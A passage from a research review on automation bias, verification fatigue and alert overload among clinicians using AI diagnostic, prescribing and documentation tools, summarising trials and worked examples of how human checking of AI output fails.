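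Both results could also be explained by the readers becoming less willing to recall women in the second round, which would make them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The study can't fully exclude this because everybody read without AI first. Sánchez reports that eye movements changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong, which is some evidence against a general change in behaviour, but ten readers are too few to settle the question.

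### Physicians with a flawed language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

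Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physician's top diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the overall loss of 14 points means an average loss of about 28 points in them. The physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in each group did. The effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may therefore be even larger.

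Like Dratsch and colleagues, the researchers compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI. They showed that errors in the model's output matter a great deal, but not that the physicians would have done better without the model. The Jabbour trial did measure accuracy without AI, and clinicians were about 11 points less accurate when they used its biased model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a similar result from a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below baseline.

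Every participant in the Pakistan trial had taken the training course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have lost 14 points or 30. As Sánchez notes, it therefore can't show that training is ineffective, although it is sometimes cited as proof.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. The test the researchers had in mind requires at least 25%.

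Each expert made estimates for 20 images without AI and, at least two weeks later, for the same 20 with an AI estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran during half the images in each round. The AI was a working model, so its mistakes were real. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% minimum, against his or her own earlier judgement. The switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, a net increase of nine wrong decisions. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the lower average error, but a laboratory that used the estimates to decide which samples to test might see no benefit.

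Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 spoiled decisions as an automation bias rate of about 7%, within the older range of 6% to 11%. Like Goddard's 5.2%, this rate is a share of all decisions, including those where the AI was right.

The AI may also not have caused some of the 38. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot between pathologists, and presumably between two attempts by the same pathologist, so an expert who estimated 27% in the first round might well have estimated 23% in the second without any advice. No group repeated the task without AI, so the experiment couldn't show how often this happens.

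They also measured anchoring, using a statistical model that treats the final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The weights were 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's, so if the AI's figure had been 10 points higher, the expert's final estimate would have been about 4.4 points higher on average. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether this made their own better or worse.

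### When clinicians ignored good advice

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians from family, internal and emergency medicine to diagnose written cases with their usual resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

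The physicians therefore had a tool that outperformed them but gained almost nothing from using it. This looks like under-reliance, but Goh and colleagues did not measure the cause. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions and never seen the correct diagnosis. A hospital would respond differently to these two problems.

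The evidence is more direct when researchers know what each clinician saw. By the estimate above, Goddard's GPs ignored about 62% of the good advice that could have corrected their prescriptions. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), their first report on the pathology experiment, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues found that experts were mostly unwilling to accept advice that contradicted their own judgement about the 25% minimum, whether or not the advice was right. The researchers suggest that automation bias may not be the main bias in this kind of work.

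*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study, examined how radiologists reading a mammogram respond to a first opinion from an AI or a human colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a human. Second readers dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a human), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms.

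Radiologists may simply find an AI's mistakes easier to recognise than a colleague's, rather than being more sceptical of machines. A faint cancer that one radiologist misses is likely to be difficult for the next to spot too, whereas an AI may flag something that any radiologist can see is a skin fold.

Sánchez describes an experiment that avoids this problem, in which physicians received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount either way. This suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias would also occur with advice from a confident colleague. The distinction matters less to a manufacturer than to a psychologist, since wrong advice can harm a patient whatever its source. But wrong advice from software could reach more patients than a colleague's would, because a hospital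 may run the same software on all of them.

In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bone disease, radiologists also overruled an AI successfully. A majority of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them (88%). Most of the AI's errors in these cases were missed fractures. The 88% figure covers only disagreements, so it leaves out cases where most radiologists accepted an error by the AI.

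The AI also made the radiologists agree more with one another. Agreement per examination rose from 0.52 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Second readers are useful because they make different mistakes from first readers. If two radiologists agree because they both followed the same software, the second reading offers less protection than it appears to.

### Why the numbers differ so much

| Study | How often the output was wrong | What the researchers compared | Result |
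|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard | 30% of advice | Each GP before and after advice | 27 right answers spoiled, or 5% of all decisions |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% of suggestions in the main set | Wrong suggestions with right ones | Accuracy 37 to 60 points lower |
| Chen and colleagues, in AuntMinnie | 47% of cases | Each reader with and without AI | Sensitivity 32 points lower for cancers the AI missed |
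| Qazi and colleagues | 50% of cases in one group | Flawed advice with unaltered advice | Reasoning score 14 points lower over all six cases |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Each expert with and without AI | 38 right answers spoiled, or 7% of all decisions |

The smallest figures, 5% and 7%, are shares of all decisions, so a researcher could halve them by making the AI wrong half as often. Goddard's 5% becomes about 34% with the denominator that measures over-reliance. The largest figures come from Dratsch and colleagues, who compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so their figures include the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. Because the studies measured different things, the table doesn't show that radiologists are ten times more easily misled than GPs.

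Real differences probably remain even so. Clinicians in these studies made different kinds of decision, with different amounts of help in checking the advice.

### Experience and confidence

One of the more consistent findings is that less experienced clinicians follow AI more. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as beginners when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on AI with a version of the weight of advice that runs from 0 to 1. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09), so across their four groups, from under 5 years to over 15, the most experienced would score about 0.18 lower than the least. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, residents and less experienced readers also tended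 to change their initial assessments more.

Clinicians who follow the AI more benefit when it is right. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a 2025 study from Singapore, AI raised the sensitivity of junior residents from 56.9% to 61.6% and of senior residents from 55.4% to 64.1%. The consultants' gain, from 68.5% to 70.5%, was not statistically significant. So a hospital that restricted AI to its most experienced doctors would reduce over-reliance but lose much of the benefit.

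It is less clear whether experience makes clinicians better at judging advice or only less willing to change their minds. In Goddard's experiment, GPs who had practised longer changed fewer prescriptions (correlation −0.61), but the more experienced half did not make significantly fewer changes from right to wrong. The expert radiologists in the Dratsch experiment seem to have been more discerning, because they resisted wrong suggestions without obviously doing worse when the suggestion was right, where all three groups scored about 80%. However, they may have known the right answer more often.

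Expertise does not remove automation bias either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including some experts, followed wrong AI advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable. According to the review, no known experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning, so applying the X-ray findings to ultrasound is an extrapolation.

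Clinicians' confidence has different effects before and after they see the advice. The GPs in Goddard's study were less confident in the prescriptions they later changed, and pathologists who were more confident in their own first estimates relied slightly less on the AI, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. However, pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. The GPs' confidence also rose slightly after they saw the advice. A clinician's confidence in an answer after reading the AI's output may therefore come partly from the AI's agreement, so a hospital shouldn't treat it as evidence that somebody checked the answer.

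### Time pressure and difficulty

In the pathology study, experts turned 19 right decisions into wrong ones with the countdown and 19 without it, out of 280 each time. But they relied more on the AI under time pressure. Their average reliance score was 0.55 instead of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p < 0.01), and the AI's weight in their final estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. In the spoiled decisions, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But each average is based on only 19 decisions, with standard deviations of about 21 and 17, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The finding that experts relied more on the AI is better supported because it is based on nearly all of the estimates.

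The researchers acknowledge that a countdown also differs from the time pressure in a busy laboratory. Pathologists there face a pile of specimens and can spend longer on a difficult one if they hurry the others. Studies outside medicine conflict too. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Goddard had planned to test time pressure on GPs but dropped the test because too few took part.

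The results on case difficulty also conflict. GPs in Goddard's experiment changed about as many prescriptions from right to wrong in medium cases as in hard ones, although the total was too small to rule out a difference. The review for sonographers describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

Part of the confusion may be that a "difficult" case can be hard to diagnose or hard to check. A rare disease may be hard to diagnose unaided but easy to confirm once somebody has suggested it, perhaps with a single blood test. The percentage of tumour cells in an image is easy to guess but tedious to verify, because the only real check is to count the cells. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to the software when its output was harder to check.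 The difficulty of checking seems a better guide for manufacturers than the difficulty of the diagnosis.

### Type of output

Sánchez uses the same idea to explain why AI has helped more in reading images than in open-ended diagnosis. A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, and checking that spot takes only a moment. A diagnosis in fluent prose is much harder to check, because the doctor has to redo most of the reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits several results. The readers in Chen's study could dismiss false marks by looking at them, but when the AI missed a cancer, they had no mark to show them where to look.

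Chen and colleagues suggest that vendors should give priority to reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks anyway. But extra marks slow readers down, from a median of 25 seconds on cases without marks to 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

In the Dratsch experiment, by contrast, many radiologists who saw a complete rating made errors by following it. Because a rating is a conclusion, checking it means rating the whole image again. The ranked lists of diagnoses that Spitzer and colleagues tested had a similar effect.

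An AI output can also change a clinician's recommendation without changing how they read the image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, compared their BI-RADS ratings with their recommendations for treatment or follow-up. Wrong risk estimates from an AI reduced the accuracy of the recommendations but did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the ratings. Even when trainees had rated the image correctly, they changed the recommendation to match the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. Trainees gave a wrong rating but the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations.

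A usability test that measured only how trainees read the image would therefore have missed most of the effect. The AI may have influenced biopsy decisions more because BI-RADS gives trainees written criteria to follow when they read an image, whereas deciding whether to biopsy involves weighing risks, and the AI had just supplied a number for the risk.

Much less is known about software that writes a whole clinical note from a recorded consultation. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, suggests that a clinician might accept a draft that omits an important symptom, and that later doctors might reason from the faulty note. Nobody has shown how automation bias works when the output is a narrative rather than a single recommendation. Ekstrom reviewed six published evaluations of such software in real clinics, and none had studied its long-term effects on clinicians' thinking.

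### From the laboratory to the clinic

The systems in these experiments made serious errors in 30% to 50% of cases. The obvious objection is that the experiments exaggerate the danger, because no hospital would knowingly buy a device that made serious errors so often.

They do exaggerate the number of errors, as some invented figures show. Suppose clinicians are right alone in 80% of cases, and abandon a right answer 30% of the time when the AI contradicts it wrongly. For 1,000 patients:

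| | AI wrong for | Clinician right alone | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, AI wrong 30% of the time | 300 | 240 | 72 |
| Clinic, AI wrong 2% of the time | 20 | 16 | about 5 |
| Clinic, if over-reliance rises to 60% | 20 | 16 | about 10 |

The last row is included because over-reliance may not stay at 30%. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, so clinicians become less able to catch the failures that remain. People in an experiment who see a wrong answer every third case soon have more reason to be careful than a doctor who rarely sees one. The experiments may therefore overstate how often AI misleads clinicians but understate how likely a clinician is to follow any particular wrong output.

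The test cases were also unlike ordinary work. Two thirds of the mammograms in Chen's study showed cancer, compared with about 6 in 1,000 women in the Swedish screening trial described earlier. Readers who expect to find cancer probably search harder for it, in which case the experiment underestimates how many cancers they would miss in ordinary screening. Participants also knew that carelessness would not harm a patient, which could have the opposite effect. Rosbach and colleagues left out clinical background information, and say this may have made their experts less diligent than usual. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that nearly all of the randomised evidence on language models comes from written cases or structured tasks. In a real consultation, the doctor is still questioning the patient when the advice arrives.

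These differences don't all skew laboratory results in the same direction, so there is no simple factor by which to discount those results. Evidence from real patients would be better, but there is little of it.

The clearest example concerns electrocardiograms (ECGs), which software has interpreted for decades. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that software had wrongly diagnosed as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Under ISO 14971, those patients were in a hazardous situation. Clinicians caught the error in most cases, and the figures don't show how many of the remaining ECGs they would have misread without the software.

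The Swedish screening trial is the strongest evidence that over-reliance need not outweigh the benefits of AI. If radiologists had missed many more cancers because the AI failed to flag them, more women should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. Sánchez reports 1.55 such diagnoses per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading also had higher sensitivity (80.5% against 73.8%) and the same specificity. These are net results, so some cancers may have gone unnoticed because of the AI, but it is unlikely that drops as large as the 32 points in Chen's study were common enough to cancel out the gains.

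*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for over-reliance in physicians' notes. The researchers did little better than chance when they tried to tell which notes came from physicians who had the chatbot's help. They also found no significant differences between the two groups in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

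That conclusion is too strong. The notes would also look alike if physicians copied the chatbot freely but it mostly wrote what they would have written anyway. The researchers did not plant wrong advice, which would have been hard to justify with real patients, and a few diagnoses made worse by the chatbot would barely change the average note. The trial does suggest that the chatbot did not greatly change how physicians worked.

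Legal claims may eventually provide another source of evidence. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify the use of AI in patient care as a possible factor. Such claims will be difficult to use as evidence of automation bias, because a medical record may show that the doctor agreed with the software but rarely shows what the doctor would have decided without it.

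## Verification fatigue and alert overload

Verification fatigue is the risk that clinicians get worse at catching wrong outputs as they go on checking. The IMDRF working group names this risk in N93 without defining it. Experiments on automation bias instead measure how often clinicians follow a wrong output. There is good evidence that people often miss software's mistakes, but very little on whether they miss more as they keep checking, and the best long-term data come from programmers rather than clinicians.

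### A definition that a manufacturer can test

The working definition of verification fatigue covers a decline in how carefully or how successfully a person checks outputs. Success matters more for a risk file, since a missed bleed harms the patient however carefully the doctor looked. The simplest measure of success is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the checker catches. A manufacturer could therefore define verification fatigue as a fall over time in one person's detection rate for errors of similar difficulty.

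The manufacturer also has to choose which periods to compare, and a sensible test would look for declines both within a day and over months. If a doctor catches fewer errors at 5 p.m. than at 9 a.m. and recovers overnight, the hospital could shorten her reviewing sessions. If she catches fewer in June than in January, she has probably learned that checking rarely finds anything, so sleep won't help. "Fatigue" describes the daily decline better, but the working group's warning that interaction risks may develop over time fits the slower one.

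| Problem | What happens | How it differs from verification fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | The clinician stops responding to warnings | The device asks for attention and doesn't get it. Verification fatigue needs no warning at all |
| General tiredness | The clinician gets worse at everything | Accuracy without AI falls by a similar amount |
| Automation bias | The clinician follows the device over his or her own knowledge | It can be at full strength on the first day, whereas verification fatigue is a change over time |

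Verification fatigue, general tiredness and loss of skill overlap in practice, so a hospital needs to have doctors do some work without AI for comparison. If a doctor's accuracy on scans without AI falls by 10 points during a shift, and her detection of AI errors also falls by 10 points, general tiredness explains both. Over several months, the same comparison helps avoid mistaking loss of skill for verification fatigue, because a doctor who has become worse at spotting small bleeds will catch fewer of the software's misses even if she checks as hard as ever.

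### Why checking gets worse

People find it hard to watch for rare events, and their detection rate tends to fall the longer they watch. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people who use imperfect decision support are least likely to catch its errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. These conditions are all common in hospitals.

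The decline doesn't appear in every task. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of texts and picked the one they thought a human had written. They picked the text from the control group 45.9% of the time in the first third of a session, 45.7% in the middle third and 46.0% in the last. But these figures are close to the 50% that guessing would give, so the judges had little skill that could decline.

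Rare errors are hard to catch, however long the task lasts. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are costly, cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. A more accurate model makes its remaining errors rarer, so checking its output properly can cost more. The paper also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate. Hospitals do not usually plan to raise doctors' pay for this checking as the software improves.

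Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which a full check takes 27 minutes, at 3 minutes per lookup, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. The check saves time on average only if the chance of an error exceeds 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. In medicine, a missed error can do far more harm than wasting 10 hours. If it were as bad as losing 1,000 hours, a full check would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.045%. However, the doctor has to spend the 27 minutes, while most of the harm from a missed error falls on the patient.

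The paper tested its predictions on an AI model that reviewed AI drafts, so the results don't show how quickly people tire. When the experimenters told the AI reviewer that 3% of drafts were defective, it made about 7 fewer lookups than when they told it the true rate of 30%. An AI reviewer presumably doesn't get bored, so believing that the drafts are reliable seems to be enough to reduce checking.

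When a doctor has a backlog, every minute spent checking one draft delays everything else in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this situation mathematically. In the model, a rational reviewer checks a draft only if the apparent risk of an error exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises as the queue grows, so riskier drafts go through unchecked. Checking could therefore decline on a hospital's busiest days even if nobody is fatigued, and rest breaks wouldn't fix that.

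### Why omissions are hard to catch

*For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, says that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has to recognise what is absent. A doctor may notice a drug the software invented because its name is on the page, but to catch a missing drug, the doctor has to remember that it should be there.

Omissions also seem to be more common than hallucinations (statements with no basis in the original). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from experiments with AI-written notes. The hallucination rate was 1.47%, and the omission rate was 3.45%. The evaluators judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or management.

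Good prose can hide such gaps. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) cites a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries in which reviewers rated the AI's and physicians' versions equal in overall quality. But the AI's summaries contained more errors, mostly omissions, and received higher ratings for potential harm. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent writing makes doctors trust a draft more than they should, but found no study that tested this directly.

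### Verification complexity

Some outputs take far more work to check than others. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) uses the term "verification complexity" for the mental work a person must do to establish whether the automation is right. This work grows with the number of facts to find and combine.

| Output | What the checker has to do |
|---|---|
| A mark on a CT scan | Look at the marked spot |
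| A warning about a prescription | Compare the drug's listed risks with the patient's illnesses, test results and other medicines |
| "No bleeding found" | Search the whole scan |
| A discharge letter | Compare the letter with several days of notes, including facts that the letter leaves out |

Lyell and Coiera reviewed research published from 1983 to 2015 on errors that resulted from people working with automation. They screened 890 papers and kept 40, only six of them from health care. They found automation bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking, although most researchers had believed it occurs only when people do several tasks at once. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and their output was complex to verify.

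This association comes from a scattered set of studies, few of which reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. It also concerns automation bias, not a decline in checking over time. But verification complexity may well affect how quickly checking declines, because a doctor has more reason to skip a check that means rereading the chart than one that takes two seconds.

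*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) reports an experiment that recorded how 120 senior medical students checked medication alerts in a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario asked for either three medicines or eight, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The students could open a drug reference at any time, and the researchers had told them that the alerts might be wrong and that the reference should take priority. In the scenarios with incorrect alerts, the system warned about a harmless medicine instead of the dangerous one.

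Students who opened the reference spent 34.0% of their task time reading it when they had no alerts, 18.2% when alerts were correct and 26.6% when alerts were incorrect. Part of this drop is sensible, since a correct alert identifies which medicine to look up. But students also checked less when alerts were incorrect, and those who made errors had spent a smaller share of their time on the reference.

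The students spent an average of 33.6% of their time on the reference when the list had three medicines, and 19.5% when it had eight. The median scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds with three medicines and 5 minutes 25 seconds with eight, so they spent roughly a minute on the reference either way, although the longer list gave them more than twice as much to check. (This estimate is crude because it multiplies an average by a median.) *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, a 2026 analysis of AI documentation, suggests that clinicians have a "finite verification budget", and the students behaved much as if they did. Yet they made no more automation bias errors on the longer lists, which Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera found puzzling. This result counts against any simple rule that less checking time means more errors.

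With incorrect alerts, 46% of students prescribed the dangerous medicine despite opening the reference that would have warned them, and 35% did so with no alerts. A hospital that uses opened source documents to measure error detection will therefore overestimate how many errors doctors catch.

The experiment can't show whether people check less carefully over time, because each student completed only a few short scenarios, in random order, and the analysis did not compare early scenarios with late ones.

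### How many errors get through

The number of wrong outputs that get past the checker is:

Errors that get through = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a hospital replaces a model that is wrong 5% of the time with one that is wrong 1% of the time. Suppose also that its doctors, who now rarely see errors, catch 40% of them instead of 80%. Both detection rates are invented.

| | Old model | New model | New model, three times the outputs |
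|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 4 | 12 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 6 | 18 |

The new model makes one-fifth as many errors as the old one, but the number that doctors miss falls by only 40%. The new model can't do worse than the old one here, because even if doctors stopped checking altogether, only 10 errors would get through, the same number as before. With a smaller gain in accuracy, more errors could get through than before. If the new model were wrong 2.5% of the time and the doctors' detection rate still fell to 40%, 15 errors would get through, 50% more than with the old model.

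The last column may be closer to what happens when software is cheap and quick. *Flow-by-Flow* gives a similar example, in which AI triples the number of applications an agency reviews. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

The table also shows that a doctor catches an error in one of every 25 outputs with the old model and one of every 250 with the new one. If she checks 50 outputs a day, she finds an error from the new model about once a week. This very likely affects how she reads the 249 outputs in which she finds no error.

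The detection rate has to include errors in outputs that nobody checks. If doctors review only 70% of outputs and catch 80% of the errors in those, the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, and 22 of the old model's 50 errors get through, compared with 10 if doctors reviewed every output. Better training in spotting errors would help much less here than a check that people cannot skip.

The formula gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a missing blood thinner, so a manufacturer should apply it separately to errors that could cause serious harm. These errors may also have a different detection rate.

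### Alert fatigue

The warnings that cause alert fatigue can be very frequent. The review *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* reports that intensive care staff may face more than 1,000 alarms in a shift, or about one every 43 seconds if the shift lasts 12 hours.

Alert fatigue leads to under-reliance, as when a nurse ignores a correct warning, whereas verification fatigue leads to over-reliance, as when a doctor accepts a wrong output. A manufacturer can easily reduce one problem by worsening the other. Raising the CT software's alert threshold, for example, would produce fewer alarms but leave the doctor to find more bleeds without an alert.

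A high rate of dismissed alerts doesn't prove fatigue, because when most alerts are false, as in the earlier worked example, even a doctor who carefully examines every one will dismiss most of them. To show fatigue, a hospital would need to find that staff respond to a smaller share of the correct alerts as the total number of alerts rises.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* is a survey of 65 radiologists about software much like the CT example. Of these, 30.8% agreed that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their own decisions. This differs from typical alert fatigue, in which people start ignoring alerts. Each false alarm may make a radiologist look again at a normal scan, even if she ends up dismissing the alarm.

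Only 6.2% of respondents agreed that they examined a scan less thoroughly after the AI had called it negative. That is reassuring if true, but people are poor judges of their own attention. The ten readers in Chen's mammography study missed far more of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked, although their eye movements barely changed. They might well also have denied examining those scans less thoroughly.

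### Workflow disruption

Poorly integrated software gives clinicians more to check. In the survey of radiologists, 49.2% agreed that the software fitted smoothly into their imaging or reporting system, and only 29.2% recommended keeping it. *For the record* describes a comparison of note-writing tools in which signing in and launching took four to seven steps. Most of the tools also required the clinician to copy the note and paste it into the patient's record, so she had to check that the note was right and that she had pasted it into the right record.

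*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, says it remains unclear whether AI systems reduce clinicians' overall mental burden or move it from writing to checking. Nurses interviewed for *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses* described having to cross-check both references invented by chatbots and false alarms from clinical systems, a burden the study calls "verification overload". These interviews are decent evidence that checking is tiring, but they can't show that tired nurses miss more errors.

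In a risk analysis, workflow disruption belongs before verification fatigue in the sequence of events, because each extra step takes time that the clinician could have spent reviewing the output.

### AI-drafted replies to patients

Many hospitals let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and some now have a language model draft replies for the doctor to read, edit if necessary and send. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. The drafts were longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time.

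Low use and frequent editing suggest that doctors were not approving every draft unchecked. But most of this evidence comes from early pilots, when the tool was new and its drafts needed obvious work. It is weak evidence of how carefully a doctor checks drafts after approving several thousand good ones.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the largest study in this area, which compared AI-generated replies with real ones and covered 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. As the title suggests, a doctor who has to correct a bad draft can lose the time the software was supposed to save, which gives doctors an incentive to correct less.

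Some errors in a reply are easy to overlook because the medical content is fine. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test with messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17, where the writer may be a parent. GPT-4 correctly identified 76% of the messages written by a parent or other proxy. In the remaining 24%, a doctor who checked only the medical advice could approve a reply addressed to the wrong person. GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer ones can presumably still make mistakes about context that the doctor has no reason to check.

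Researchers often measured how much doctors changed a draft and how long the messages were. Neither measurement is enough to tell whether a dangerous error reached a patient, since a doctor can soften the greeting and shorten the second paragraph but leave the wrong dose in place.

### AI-written visit notes

An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and the usual safety argument is that the doctor reviews the draft before signing. *From authoring to editing*, a 2026 framework for trainees, points out that this safeguard works only if the doctor is competent at reviewing and does the review, and that the published evidence addresses neither condition. Most studies measure time saved and the burden on staff.

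Human review can work. *For the record* reports that it cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often makes nonsense of the sentence, so these errors are easier to catch than a language model's, which usually make sense.

It is harder to say how often clinicians review their drafts. Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital in early 2026, and 56 of them used generative AI, mainly ChatGPT, for documentation at least weekly. These regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line, so they put nearly a third into the record without a full check. Of these regular users, 64.3% had found at least one error that could have affected a patient.

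Users who trusted the software more checked less of its output (correlation −0.31). That correlation would account for only about a tenth of the variation in checking, and a single survey can't establish its cause. Trust might lead clinicians to check less, or those who don't check might trust the software more because they never see its mistakes. The percentages are also the clinicians' own estimates, which are more likely to overstate how much they check than to understate it.

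*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* measured how clinicians edited 248 draft notes. They added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. In total, they added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. The additions suggest that the drafts left out a good deal and that clinicians noticed at least some of it. The small number of deletions could mean that the drafts contained few false statements or that clinicians didn't look for them.

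The same study allowed 3.1 hours for reading all the drafts, or about 45 seconds each. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. A clinician reading at normal speed can notice an odd sentence, but checking the note also requires recalling what the patient said. Claims about time saved may therefore depend on how little checking the researchers assume.

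Other studies ask physicians to rate the drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and evaluated 356 of them, scoring any error from 0 to 5 for potential harm. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians also audited random notes of their own. These reviews are an inexpensive way to find out what kinds of error a scribe makes, but they cannot measure the detection rate because physicians can only report the errors they notice.

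### Which of these tools are medical devices

Much of this evidence comes from software that may not count as a medical device. Under the US rules on decision support, the bleed detector is a device, but some prescribing alerts may not be.

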